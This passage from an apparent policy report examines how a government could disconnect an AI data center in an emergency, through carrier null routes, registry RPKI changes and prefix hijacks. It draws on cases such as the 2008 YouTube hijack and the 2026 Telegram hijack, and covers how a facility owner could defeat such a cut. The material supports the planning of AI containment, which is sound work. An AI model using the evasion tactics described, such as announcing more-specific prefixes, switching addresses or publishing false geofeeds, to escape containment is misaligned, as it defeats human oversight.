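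Even networks that used BGPsec might keep the route. Kent and Ma expect them to prefer routes with a valid signature to competing routes without one. If every path to a prefix had lost its signature in the same way, no path would have an advantage, and routers would still choose one. Rothenberger and colleagues' description would fit networks that rejected such routes outright.

On today's internet, revoking a certificate affects routing through the ROAs it cancels. Vermeer is right that revoking a high-level certificate invalidates everything below it, but most of the affected routes would become "not found" rather than "invalid". A mass revocation of the tier-1 carriers' certificates would make their customers easier to hijack, but most would stay connected.

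### How many networks would drop an invalid route?

A conflicting ROA could do more, depending on how many networks enforce ROV. APNIC estimated in February 2026 that 26.6% of its measurement points worldwide had ROV, with 61.3% in ARIN's region, 35.3% in RIPE NCC's and 13.2% in its own. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) measured networks instead and found that 2,942 of 21,827 ASes filtered invalid routes or had a carrier that did so for them, while only 1,127 filtered the routes themselves. According to Chung's slides, about 74% of the top 5,000 ASes run ROV, but that would be some 3,700 networks, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

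These percentages understate the effect because large carriers filter for their customers. When Comcast began to reject Chung's test route, 94 networks lost it at once. Carriers A and B matter most for the example facility. If both check their customers' announcements and drop invalid ones, the /22 won't spread beyond them, and the home user from the earlier example loses the connection. The exchange port and private link would remain, although peers at the exchange that enforce ROV would also drop the route.

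The best recent measurement covers only IPv6. From April to July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced paths from 1,811 ASes to prefixes that had invalid routes. In their main round, 25.1% of traces to prefixes with no alternative route still headed for the invalid origin, and most of the others stopped early. To check whether filtering was the reason, they repeated the traces to 25 prefixes after the routes had become valid. Of the traces they could not resolve earlier, 91.3% now headed for the right network. If those 25 prefixes are typical, filtering had blocked about two-thirds of the paths.

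Operators also seem to make exceptions for invalid routes that have an innocent explanation, such as one company running both the network named in the ROA and the network making the announcement. When there was no alternative route, an average of 30.1% of the ASes measured still sent traffic toward prefixes with such explanations, compared with 9.7% for unexplained ones. Tian and colleagues suggest that operators may relax their filters to preserve connectivity. Operators might do the same for a well-known AI company whose routes suddenly became invalid.

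An attacker has already caused an outage this way. On 3 January 2024 a hacker logged in to the RIPE NCC account of Orange España, a Spanish telecommunications company, with the password "ripeadmin", which had appeared in a leak of stolen credentials. The hacker changed the company's RPKI settings, and many of its routes became invalid. Kentik (2025) calls the outage the first denial of service through ROV, and notes that it was possible only because other networks rejected invalid routes. A registry has more control than the hacker did, because it can also prevent the account holder from reversing the change.

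### Delays and local overrides

Networks that rely on RPKI respond more slowly than a carrier that closes its own session. Chung's team found that a change in the published records took 60 to 120 minutes to affect routing, including about 37 minutes for the step from the validator to the router. Reversing a mistaken cut would probably take about as long.

A network operator can also override the registry's data. RFC 8416, a 2018 standard, describes a local file in which an operator can set its validator to ignore particular ROAs and can add its own entries. Carrier A could use it to keep accepting the route to the facility's /22, but the exception would apply only inside Carrier A's network. Other networks that drop invalid routes would still reject it unless they made the same exception.

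Cooper and colleagues compare outright rejection with a more lenient rule, which ranks invalid routes below valid ones for the same prefix but doesn't drop them. Under this rule, the facility would stay reachable as long as the router still received an invalid route to it, which might not happen if all the router's neighbors rejected such routes. The rule protects less well against hijackers, because a router would still accept a false route to a small piece of someone's block.

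These options limit what a court could achieve through a registry. The court could get faster results by directly ordering the carriers within its reach, and carriers beyond its reach could override the ROA. The advantage of going through the registry is that it would also affect thousands of other networks that nobody would send an order to. Their validators would apply the change automatically, and most of their operators might not notice it.

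### Whose courts can reach a registry?

Each registry is a nonprofit under the law of one country. The shares of valid and not-found IPv4 routes in the table are from early 2026 and come from Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*.

| Registry | Main region | Home jurisdiction | Valid | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC | Africa | Mauritius | 56.6% | 41.4% |
| APNIC | Asia-Pacific | Australia | 55.5% | 43.9% |
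| ARIN | United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean | United States | 52.5% | 46.6% |
| LACNIC | Latin America and parts of the Caribbean | Uruguay | 66.6% | 33.1% |
| RIPE NCC | Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia | Netherlands | 74.1% | 20.6% |

Routes with "not found" status have no ROA that must be removed first, so a single conflicting ROA would make them invalid. ARIN's region has the largest share of these routes and the highest rate of ROV enforcement.

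A registry's power over a network depends on where the network's addresses came from, which may not be where the building is. Cooper and colleagues used 2012 address records to model a fully deployed RPKI and found that ARIN, through its certificate for Sprint, could cancel ROAs for networks in Europe and the Middle East. RIPE NCC could do the same in Asia and the Americas. The holders of those addresses might have no legal recourse against a registry in another country. If an American company used ARIN addresses at a data center in the Gulf, a US court could act against it through ARIN, but the host country's courts would have to use other means.

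### Police, sanctions and lawsuits

In November 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to freeze the registration of four address blocks. They were assisting an American investigation into DNSChanger, malware that sent infected computers to DNS servers run by criminals. The freeze prevented changes to the records but did not take the addresses offline. RIPE NCC complied, then sued the Dutch state to find out whether the police had the power to give such an order. It lifted the freeze in January 2012 after concluding that the legal basis was too weak, and the lawsuit ended without settling the question.

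RIPE NCC also has to apply EU sanctions. The Dutch foreign ministry considers IP address registrations to be economic resources, which sanctions law requires companies to freeze. RIPE NCC therefore stops sanctioned members from transferring their addresses or obtaining new ones, but leaves their existing registrations in place. This is much milder than the withdrawal of address rights that Ukraine requested in 2022.

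AFRINIC went further. In 2021 it terminated the membership of Cloud Innovation, a company with about six million IPv4 addresses, which AFRINIC accused of breaking the terms on which it had received them. Cloud Innovation sued in Mauritius, and the court ordered AFRINIC to restore the membership. That year the company also had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen for several months. During the years of litigation that followed, AFRINIC lost a functioning board. A court appointed a receiver in 2023, and a new board took office only after an election in September 2025.

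None of these cases involved cutting a network off through ROAs. They suggest that registries prefer freezing a record to withdrawing it, and that a member with money can resist for years. An AI company could afford better lawyers than Cloud Innovation's, and would probably ask a court for an injunction within hours. An emergency law could protect the registry from such claims, but its staff would still have to decide quickly whether the order was genuine and lawful.

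Kent and Ma warn that a change made under legal compulsion may look the same to other networks as a mistake or an attack, but that nobody will fix it soon. Operators who saw a large AI company's routes turn invalid might reasonably suspect another stolen password and override the ROA. To prevent that, the registry or the government would have to make the order public, which would also warn the facility's owner if the owner was the one resisting.

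### The cost to trust in RPKI

Cooper and colleagues compare address certificates to leases that a landlord can end on its own authority, without the protection that eviction laws give tenants. A network whose certificate is revoked can't simply get a new one for the same addresses elsewhere. Goldberg and Forrest (2014), in *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure*, argue more broadly that a hierarchy built for security can also be used to enforce unrelated policies. Heilman, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *From the Consent of the Routed*, proposed tools to detect and display RPKI changes that could take a prefix offline. Operators would still have to judge why a registry had made a change.

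A public, time-limited court order against one data center might nevertheless do little harm to RPKI if operators believed the danger was real. Governments have seized domain names for years, and people still use the domain name system.

RPKI is easier to abandon than the domain name system, however. Most people need domain names every day, while an operator can stop enforcing ROV and notice no difference until the next hijack. Operators already hesitate to enforce it, and APNIC lists their fears of losing traffic and of filtering legitimate routes among the reasons that ROV lags so far behind ROAs. A registry that deliberately made a legitimate route invalid would confirm the second fear, and each operator that stopped filtering would leave its own customers more exposed to false routes.

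Adoption could also stall among address holders, whose voluntary participation has increased coverage. ARIN's service gained 1,839 organizations in 2025, compared with 727 in 2021, Gorman reports. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a Hurricane Electric count in which 67.16% of routed prefixes had a ROA by July 2026. Companies that feared being cut off for political reasons might decline to join, although staying out would not protect them from a conflicting ROA.

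A government that can give orders to Carriers A and B therefore has little reason to also use the registry. It has the strongest reason to do so when the carriers are abroad and refuse to act but the registry is in its own country. The cut would then depend on foreign networks continuing to trust a registry that had just acted against one of its own members, and the carriers that had refused the order would already know how to override the ROA.

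## Could a state block a data center by announcing false routes?

A state with no power over the facility's carriers or registry could announce the facility's addresses from its own network, which is called a prefix hijack. Networks that accepted the announcement would send traffic meant for the facility to the state's network, which could discard it. States have caused several prefix hijacks, usually while trying to block a foreign website for their own citizens. The best-known one disrupted YouTube around the world in 2008. Most carriers now reject false routes like these.

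### Why a false route draws traffic

BGP spreads a false route in the same way as a true one. If the state's network announces the example facility's /22, routers that receive both the false route and the real one choose between them, mostly by business relationship and path length. Networks close to the state's network tend to send their traffic there, while those close to Carriers A and B still reach the facility. A false route announced through a large international carrier can spread worldwide, while one announced only to peers at a single exchange reaches those peers and their customers.

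Routers prefer the most specific match, so a false /24 inside the /22 attracts all the traffic for its 256 addresses from every network that accepts it, even if the real route is shorter. The facility could respond by announcing the same /24, and routers would again choose between two routes to the same block. Announcing an even smaller block would help little, since most networks ignore anything smaller than a /24.

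Filtering limits both kinds of false route. A carrier can list the prefixes that each customer may announce and reject the rest, or it can use ROV to drop routes that contradict a ROA.

A hijack redirects only the traffic going to the facility. The facility's packets still leave through Carriers A and B, but the replies go to the hijacker, so most connections fail.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

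On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a /24 that contained the website's addresses. YouTube was announcing only the larger /22 block that included it. Pakistan Telecom's carrier, PCCW Global, passed the false route on, and the route reached its widest extent within two minutes, according to RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*.

YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. It announced the same /24, which recovered part of its traffic, and 11 minutes later it added two /25s. Few networks accepted blocks that small. RIPE NCC's collectors received one of the /25s from only 21 of the networks that supply them with routes, and YouTube's /24 from 105.

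PCCW ended the hijack after two hours and 14 minutes by withdrawing every route that Pakistan Telecom, the national operator, had originated, including those for its own addresses. PCCW's staff had received several calls by then, some from YouTube, according to Lockhart (2008), in *YouTube IP Hijacking*. RIPE NCC notes that its data cover routes, not traffic, so they can't show how many sites lost access to YouTube.

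### Myanmar and Russia

Other domestic blocks have leaked since. After the coup in Myanmar, the transport and communications ministry ordered internet providers to block Twitter on 5 February 2021, according to the Internet Society's *Did someone try to hijack Twitter?* Lantern, a project that helps people get around censorship, reported that one provider, Campana Mythic, announced a Twitter /24 and that the route leaked to operators in Singapore and Vietnam. In *burma hijacks twitter*, the network engineer Randy Bush (2021) concluded that the big intercontinental carriers had refused the route, since only Southeast Asia seemed to be affected. He added that ROV could not have been why they refused it, because Twitter had no ROA for those addresses.

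Twitter then published ROAs for all its routes. On 28 March 2022 the Russian provider RTComm announced the same /24 for 45 minutes, but the route didn't spread far, which Madory (2022) credits to the ROA. Most users outside Europe noticed nothing, but ThousandEyes found that those who were affected could not connect at all. Neither country's leak seems to have been intended to reach foreign users.

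### India and Telegram, 2026

The most recent well-documented case began on 16 June 2026. India's government had ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram until 22 June because groups on the app were selling what they claimed were leaked papers for a medical entrance exam. At 07:17 UTC the Indian carrier Rcom began to announce several of Telegram's address ranges. Madory (2026) reports in *When Local Blocks Go Global* that only 1.6% of Kentik's routing sources saw the false route for one of these ranges, a /22. Telegram had ROAs for all its routes, which let other networks reject the false ones.

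Telegram also began announcing smaller pieces of its blocks and briefly recovered its traffic. At 16:14 UTC Rcom announced the smaller pieces too, and traffic again went to India and disappeared. Some of the false routes were still visible at 20:17 UTC, 13 hours after the first one, according to *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101* (Bhatia, 2026).

Madory thinks the incident would have stayed in India if Rcom's only transit carrier and two other Indian networks had rejected the invalid routes. One careless carrier can therefore let a false route out of a country, but carriers elsewhere can still reject it.

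Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, accused Reliance of sabotaging the service abroad. The mobile company Reliance Jio denied any involvement, according to Business Standard's *What is BGP hijacking?* (2026), and the routing data point to Rcom, a different company formerly called Reliance Communications. Madory infers that Rcom meant to capture the traffic, though probably only within India, because it pursued the smaller blocks. Bhatia suspects an engineer made a mistake with a list of prefixes, since a deliberate attacker would have disguised where the route came from.

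The domestic block didn't require false routes. Bhatia saw another carrier, Airtel, apparently drop Telegram's traffic at its own routers. Xynou and Filastò (2026) found in *India blocked Telegram during exams* that other carriers had tampered with DNS answers or interrupted connections during setup.

### The Italian police and an abandoned address block

In 2013 Italy's military police, the Carabinieri, used an announcement of somebody else's addresses to reconnect with spyware they had installed on suspects' devices. The spyware reported to a server they rented from Santrex, a hosting company popular with criminals. On 3 July Santrex's address block disappeared from the routing table for good, cutting off the server, but the devices kept trying to reach it.

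The Carabinieri asked Aruba, an Italian hosting company, to announce the address block and provide a new server at the old address. Toonk and Mahjoub (2015), in *How Hacking Team Helped Italian Special Operations Group with BGP Routing Hijack*, confirmed from routing records that Aruba announced it from 16 to 22 August. The announcement spread through the Milan exchange, and the networks that accepted it included Hurricane Electric and the Italian provider Fastweb. Telecom Italia did not accept it at first, and the police complained that some devices still couldn't connect. By 20 August the police had regained contact with three of the four devices.

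Krebs on Security (2015) reports that apparently nobody noticed the false announcement at the time. The plan became public two years later, when hackers published the emails of Hacking Team, the spyware's maker. Santrex had stopped using the addresses, so it had no service to lose and no reason to look for a rival announcement. The police also needed only the few networks that carried their suspects' traffic to accept the false route. Neither condition would hold for a state trying to cut off a working data center from the whole world.

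After a successful cut, however, the data center's addresses would be vacant, as Santrex's were. Someone else could announce them and receive requests customers were still sending. Carriers that had dropped the /22 would therefore have to reject announcements of it from anyone, not only the facility.

### How much of the internet a hijack reaches

Recent measurements suggest that filtering stops most false routes close to their source. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* counted how many of the company's vantage points saw each route in 2026. A typical valid route was visible from 596 vantage points and a typical invalid one from two. About 71% of the routes announced by the wrong network were visible from only one. Many of these are probably mistakes by small networks, so a national carrier with good connections could spread a false route further.

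A false route can also divert more traffic than such counts suggest, because a network that rejects the route may still pass packets to a carrier that accepted it. In tests by Tian and colleagues, some paths still reached invalid origins, but those prefixes had no other route, and a working data center would normally have another route.

The number of networks committing hijacks is also falling. The security company Curator counted 38.2% fewer in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and attributes the drop to ROAs, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026).

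These results require the victim to have an accurate ROA. Without one, ROV would not stop a false route, though a carrier's own lists might. A loosely written ROA can also let a false route through. On 28 August 2026 attackers announced a /24 from a block belonging to the German host Hetzner and made it look as if Hetzner had originated it. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* explains that the route passed validation because Hetzner's ROA for the surrounding /16 also allowed /24s. No genuine /24 route was competing with it.

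The Hetzner incident lasted 33 hours, though Hetzner suppressed the route for about 11 of them before it came back. While the route was active, a given server had an estimated 72% chance of sending its traffic to the attackers, according to SC Media's *BGP hijacking incident diverts traffic, targeting Softaculous and Virtualizor users*. IPinfo found the same weakness in 16.2% of the IPv4 routes that have ROAs. A data center's owner can fix this weakness by authorizing only the address blocks it announces.

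ROV can't detect a false path that ends at the right network. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes attackers who first announced Chinese carriers' addresses as their own. From 19 July they kept the correct origin and inserted their network into the path. One snapshot included such routes for 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The last of these routes disappeared from BGPKIT's samples after 14 October. A newer system, ASPA, lets a network publish a list of its legitimate carriers so that others can detect such paths. IPinfo counted 3,272 networks with ASPA records in September 2026, up from 131 a year earlier but still only about 4% of all networks.

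### Why it would fail in an emergency

A state might therefore capture a few percent of a data center's traffic or most of it, and it would not know which in advance. Even 72% would be inadequate for containing a dangerous AI system, since the rest of the internet could still exchange packets with it. A domestic block works if the false route covers one country, but isolating a data center would require the route to spread worldwide, past the filters that carriers installed after the earlier leaks.

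The owner would also resist a hijack unless it supported the cut, in which case it could withdraw its own routes. Telegram regained its traffic for a time by announcing smaller address blocks, and YouTube got its attacker's carrier to intervene. The example facility's owner could do both, and could also move the service to other addresses. These steps take an hour or more, as they did for YouTube, so a hijack might give a government some time.

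The private link would keep working because the owner's routers learn that path from their own backbone and can ignore outside announcements of the /22. Networks that peer directly with the facility would often keep their route too, at least if the false announcement were the same size. Bhatia makes this point about Telegram's direct neighbors.

The state would have to hijack at least a whole /24, so anyone else using addresses in that block would lose service too. The state's own carrier would also risk having foreign carriers reject its other routes, as PCCW did in 2008.

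If a registry replaced the facility's ROA with one naming the state's network, the hijack would be far more effective, but networks that enforce ROV would then drop the facility's route even without a hijack.

### Computer-misuse law

Laws against hacking rarely mention routing, but their wording could cover a route hijack. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information or a command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. It counts a loss of availability as damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorized acts meant to hinder access to data on any computer. A hijacker could argue that he never touched the victim's machines and only told other networks something false. That defense looks weak under the British wording, which concerns access rather than intrusion.

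Both statutes make some allowance for police and other officials acting under legal powers. These exceptions protect officials at home but don't bind a foreign prosecutor. A carrier that helps officials may also need a formal order to be covered. *State-encouraged BGP hijacking* (d'Itri, 2015), a network engineer's review of the leaked Italian emails, interprets the Carabinieri's message as a normal request for commercial services, not a mandatory order. The hosting company maintained that the announcement was fine because police had asked for it. D'Itri replied that exchanges' rules, peering agreements and transit providers all forbid announcing another network's addresses without permission. His first report, *Hacking Team and a case of BGP hijacking*, called the announcement "what would usually be considered a criminal activity".

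A state can more easily defend a block that stays within its borders. India's government ordered Telegram's service blocked in India under a section of its Information Technology Act that allows such orders, and the Delhi High Court dismissed Telegram's challenge on 19 June, according to Fatimah (2026), in *India*. The order did not require Rcom to interrupt users abroad.

### Sovereignty and the state's own territory

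Governments broadly agree that sovereignty gives them authority over networks on their territory, but they disagree about when another state's cyber operation violates it. Britain's government said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule against such operations beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. France and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a rule that an operation can break even without coercive intervention. If a state hijacked the addresses of a data center in France, France could therefore claim a violation of its sovereignty that Britain's reading might not support.

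The victim's government may respond without settling that argument. After the 2026 campaign sent Chinese users to gambling sites, China's national computer emergency team called the false routes an attack and urged registries to deregister the network responsible and carriers to reject its routes, according to Global Times' *China releases report on multi-province gambling-site redirect attacks*. A state's own network would invite the same response if it announced false routes for a foreign data center.

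A government already has authority over a data center in its own country. If Carriers A and B refused to cut the facility off, or nobody answered the phone, a state-owned carrier could block its own customers' access within minutes. It could do this by announcing false routes, but null-routing the /22 inside its own network would have the same effect without announcing anything that might leak.

The wider objection, as with politically motivated filtering, is that it would set a precedent. Kolkman calls blocking by route hijack a bad practice and worries that it will spread beyond Russia. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts, proposed in 2017 that states should not intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the internet, which includes routing. A short, narrow hijack of one data center might not count as substantial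 damage, but a government that did this would find it harder to object when another government hijacked a news site and called it an emergency.

A government can also send police to a data center on its own soil, or order the carriers to close their ports to it. A state would be most tempted to use false routes against a data center in a country whose government refused to act. That government could then ask the carriers to filter the false routes, and the carriers would have good reason to agree.

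## Can outsiders tell which addresses belong to one building?

Null routes, conflicting ROAs and false routes all act on addresses, so a government that wants to cut off one building needs a list of the addresses in use there. The building's owner has that list, but anyone else has to piece it together from other companies' records and from measurements. For the example facility, which has its own prefix, an outsider could get most of the list right. If the same building belonged to a large cloud company, an outsider probably couldn't, because the company may draw the addresses for many buildings from one pool.

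### Private records

The owner's records are the most reliable because its engineers configure the network from them. They show which machine has which address and which cable leaves through which port.

Carriers' lists of circuits and ports are nearly as good, and carriers also know which prefixes they accept over each port. But each carrier's records cover only its own links. If the owner used leased fiber to connect to Carrier A in another city, Carrier A's records would place the building in that city. An outsider also needs the companies' consent or a legal order to see any of this.

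### Cloud ranges and registry records

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish the address ranges of their clouds by region. A region is a group of data centers in one area, and the lists don't say which building uses which range. The names of cloud machines can also identify the region but not the building. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) traced where European web traffic goes and checked the results of IPmap, RIPE NCC's location service. In 31 measurements, IPmap had put Amazon machines in the United States, and the label of a Canadian region in their names was used to correct the country.

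WHOIS, the registries' public directory, lists the organization that holds each address block and its mailing address, which may be an office far from any server. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) examined 8.2 million IPv4 registrations, about eight times the number of IPv4 prefixes in the routing table. WHOIS can therefore show that a carrier has divided a block among customers when the routing table shows only the whole block.

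More than 98% of the registrations tested in one study matched measured locations, but the test only checked whether the addresses were in the registry's region and the holder's country. An employee of one registry said that the registry checks a holder's compliance with regional rules before it hands out addresses, but afterward investigates only if somebody complains.

### PeeringDB and the search for a building

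PeeringDB is a public database in which networks list the exchanges they have joined and the buildings where they can connect to others. In *Mapping Peering Interconnections to a Facility* (2015), Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues used it to work out which building a router is in. They listed 1,694 buildings where networks connect and the networks in each, adding details from the networks' websites. They then ran traceroutes, which reveal the routers along a packet's path, from more than 8,500 places.

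In one example of this method, network A has equipment in buildings 1, 2 and 5. A traceroute shows one of its routers passing traffic to an exchange that has switches in buildings 2, 4 and 5, so the router is in building 2 or 5. Another traceroute shows the same router connected directly to network C, which is in buildings 1, 2 and 3, so the router is probably in 1 or 2. Only building 2 fits both results.

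The method found a single building for about 71% of the router interfaces in the study. Two content companies checked 540 of the results for their own networks and confirmed the building in 88% and the city in 95%. If the 88% rate held for all the results, an outsider who looked for 100 interfaces would place about 62 in the right building and 9 in the wrong one, and would have no answer for 29.

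Missing records caused 70% of the errors that the companies found. Suppose network C also had equipment in building 5 but had not listed it. The router could then be in building 2 or 5, but the method would still choose 2. The researchers compared PeeringDB with the websites of 152 networks and found 1,424 entries missing from PeeringDB, affecting 61 of the networks.

The database has grown since then, but it still depends on what networks report about themselves. Anghel, Gañán and Zhauniarovich (2026), in *PeeringDB*, counted 31,666 networks in the database in January 2025, well under half of those in the routing table. They found that 241 of its AS numbers no longer belonged to anyone, and that only 77% of the networks that called themselves governmental actually were. Networks also report for themselves which buildings they are in.

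Other researchers have found PeeringDB more reliable for some purposes. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures affect internet facilities, cites a comparison with routing data in which PeeringDB was generally up to date but underrepresented small exchanges. *Detecting Network Disruptions At Colocation Facilities* (2019) reports that PeeringDB's records of which buildings an exchange uses were more accurate than its records of which buildings a network uses.

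Even a perfect version would have limited value here, because it covers places where networks meet and an AI company's own data center may not be one of them. A network's presence in a building also doesn't show that particular traffic passes through that building, as *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) points out in a comparison of 47 operators' building lists.

### Geofeeds, router names and route tags

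Address holders can also publish a geofeed, a file listing where each of their prefixes is used. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) found that more than 5,000 geofeeds covered 1.6 million prefixes in November 2026. Between 12% and 20% of links to these files failed each week, and one file in five broke the format's rules. About 3,800 prefixes, a small share of the total, had conflicting locations. In one case, an operator's two files placed the same /24 in Sydney and Singapore, and a garbled line in one seemed to place it in Hong Kong.

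A resisting owner could also publish a false location. Address holders can sign their geofeeds with RPKI keys to prove who wrote them, but a signature would not prove that the location was true. Gasser and Beverly found no signed files, and Desai, Yu and Valapu (2025) had already concluded in *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* that the signing method lacked key security features. Most geofeeds give only a city or region, according to IPinfo's *Why Geofeed Works as a Fallback, Not a Foundation*.

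Router names are sometimes more precise, because some operators include a code for the building, such as "thn" for Telehouse North in London. But Giotsas and colleagues could place only 32% of the interfaces in their study by name, because many had no name or a name without a location. Codes can also mislead. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) found a router belonging to the carrier GTT whose name contained "mct", the airport code for Muscat in Oman, but latency measurements showed that it was in North America.

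Carriers also attach tags to routes, and some tags record the city where the carrier received the route. Krenc, Hariprasad and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding City-Level Routing using BGP Location Communities*, developed a way to work out what undocumented tags mean. They tested it on 1,595 tags with known locations. It gave a location for 1,482 of them, and 80% of these were within 70 kilometers of the right place, according to APNIC's *Towards understanding city-level routing using BGP location communities* (2026). A circle of that radius can contain all the data centers of a large city, and the servers may be far from where the carrier received the route.

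### Latency and location databases

Light travels through fiber at about 204 kilometers per millisecond. If a machine answers a test packet within one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 204 kilometers there and back, so the machine is no more than 102 kilometers from the sender. Measurements from several places narrow the area further.

Latency measurements are good for disproving a stated location but poor for identifying a building. A reply would have to arrive within about a hundredth of a millisecond to show that a machine is within one kilometer, and delays inside routers and servers can easily exceed that. IPinfo, which sells location data, says it can assign addresses to a known building if they reply in under a millisecond. But a reply that takes half a millisecond could come from up to 51 kilometers away, so latency alone can't support that claim.

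Companies such as IPinfo and MaxMind combine latency with registry records, geofeeds and other sources. Leung and Gasser tested these companies' databases on looking glasses, which are public test servers with locations stated by their operators. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) used an easier test, checking only whether a database's location is physically possible given the measured latency. The table shows the results for IPv4.

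| Database | Right country for a looking glass | Right city for a looking glass | Possible location, routers | Possible location, other addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPinfo | 95.7% | 78.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| DB-IP (paid) | 64.7% | 30.4% | 84.7% | 97.9% |
| IP2Location | 56.3% | 27.4% | 80.7% | 97.8% |
| MaxMind (paid) | 58.7% | 16.0% | 78.7% | 96.9% |

IPinfo came first in every column, but it employs the researchers behind both studies. The gap between the two tests matters more than the ranking. MaxMind's locations were possible for 97% of ordinary addresses, but it named the right city for only 16% of the looking glasses. For 10% of the looking glasses in IPv4 and 38% in IPv6, no database came within 20 kilometers. Looking glasses are often in commercial data centers, so they probably resemble an AI company's servers more than home connections do.

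Databases usually give one location to a whole block of addresses, even though the machines using it may be far apart. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), based on 37,302 observations in 175 countries, found that large blocks help explain why the databases are less accurate in poorer countries and on mobile networks.

### Where addresses and buildings come apart

Even with accurate records, an address may not correspond to one building, because a company that uses anycast has the same address in use at several sites. Marques and Gasser detected such addresses by comparing latencies. If test machines in Paris and Tokyo each receive an answer within two milliseconds, the address must be in use near both cities. They excluded these addresses because no single location could be right. Null-routing such an address everywhere would affect every site that uses it.

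Traffic can also enter a company's network far from its servers. A cloud company may receive a packet in Frankfurt and carry it over its own network to another country. Many exchange members connect from a distance through a reseller. About 20% of AMS-IX's members did so in 2013, according to Giotsas and colleagues. *Too Remote to Be Local* (2025) used three million traceroutes to find remote connections on the way to anycast addresses.

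Outsiders can often detect a remote member, though. The method in *O Peer, Where Art Thou?* (2019) classified 93% of the exchange connections it tested as local or remote, with about 95% accuracy. Incomplete records of which networks were in which building caused some of the errors.

Most of a cluster's servers may have only internal addresses, and the gateway that connects them to the internet may be in another building. An outsider who measured every public address in the region could then find none in the building that holds the AI servers. Finding out which building is running a particular AI model is harder still.

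### The example facility

For the example facility, the registry would show that the owner holds the /22, though the address listed may be its headquarters. The routing table would show the facility's AS announcing the /22. PeeringDB might list the exchange, and latency measurements could rule out the addresses being in a distant city. Carriers A and B could then confirm that they receive the prefix through ports at this building. A null route for the /22 would cover 1,024 addresses and would not affect unrelated customers if the owner shares none of them.

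Some of the building's addresses are outside the /22. An exchange gives each member's router an address from the exchange's own range, and carriers usually do the same for their links. The out-of-band link, if there is one, may use a mobile or broadband company's address. Blocking the /22 would affect none of these addresses, while disabling the ports would cut off all but the out-of-band link's.

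The owner could also have moved one of the four /24s in the /22 to another data center. If it kept the same AS number, the routing table might look almost the same, and a null route for the whole /22 would also block traffic to the other site. Carriers A and B would know whether they still received traffic for that /24 at this building.

### The same building in a cloud region

Now suppose that a cloud company owns the building. It is one of eight data centers in a region that share one /16, or 65,536 addresses. The AI cluster has 16 gateways, each with an address from a different /24. Other customers use the remaining addresses, four each. Cloud companies rarely say how many customers share a range, so these figures are illustrative.

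| What carriers block | Addresses blocked | Unrelated customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 gateway addresses | 16 | None |
| The 16 /24s that contain them | 4,096 | 1,020 to 4,080 |
| The whole /16 | 65,536 | 16,380 |

The middle row depends on how the cloud company hands out addresses. Blocking the 16 /24s affects 1,020 customers if each customer's four addresses are in the same /24, and 4,080 if no customer has more than one address in the blocked ranges. When carriers block the whole /16, about seven-eighths of the customers they cut off are in the other seven buildings, assuming customers are spread evenly.

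Blocking a cloud company's whole AS would be far worse, and Amazon isn't the only company that uses one AS for many buildings. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) found that the machines rented for the study in different Microsoft regions were all in one AS.

Blocking the 16 gateway addresses is the only option that leaves the other customers alone, but it depends on the cloud company's help. An outsider could find the gateways that accept public connections, but might miss those that the servers use only for outgoing traffic. Single addresses are also too small to withdraw from global routing, so every carrier that serves the region would have to null-route them in its own network. The cloud company could then give the cluster new addresses from the /16 within minutes, and the carriers would be blocking 16 addresses that belonged to somebody else.

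Disabling a port may not help either. Carriers often connect to a cloud company at a few sites that serve the whole region, so the building may have no carrier port.

### Cutting the wrong site, or missing part of the right one

If carriers cut off the wrong site, its customers will complain, and the carriers can restore service once they recognize the mistake. A missed link at the right site may go unnoticed by outsiders and is more dangerous in an emergency, as McColo's brief reconnection showed. Giotsas and colleagues' results suggest that failures to locate an interface would be more common than wrong locations, since their method found no building for about three times as many interfaces as it would have misplaced.

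A government may block larger address ranges to avoid missing links. In the cloud region, that would cut off thousands of customers to cover addresses the cluster may not use, and it would leave private links up. It would be better to get the address list from the owner and the port lists from each carrier, disconnect those addresses and ports, and then test from inside the building whether any machine can still reach the outside. That test can reveal links missing from every list, but it requires the owner's cooperation or officials with access to the servers.

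### What operators could register in advance

According to Beverly and colleagues, ARIN requires a holder that reassigns a block of eight or more IPv4 addresses to record the reassignment within seven days. This is a registry policy, not a law, and it tracks who uses the addresses but not in which building. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data center companies to give national authorities their IP ranges, but not to match those ranges to buildings.

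A regulator could ask the owner of each large AI data center to file:

- every prefix in use at the building, with the shared ones marked and an estimate of how many other customers use them;
- every gateway that serves machines without public addresses, including gateways in other buildings;
- every link that leaves the building, with the carrier, the circuit number and the place where it ends.

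It could also require the cluster to use addresses that it shares with nobody else. One /24, which has 256 addresses, would be enough for the 16 gateways in the cloud example and would cost little compared with the cluster. Carriers could then block that /24 everywhere without affecting other customers. This rule would probably help more than a detailed filing about shared addresses, which could be out of date by the time anyone needed it.

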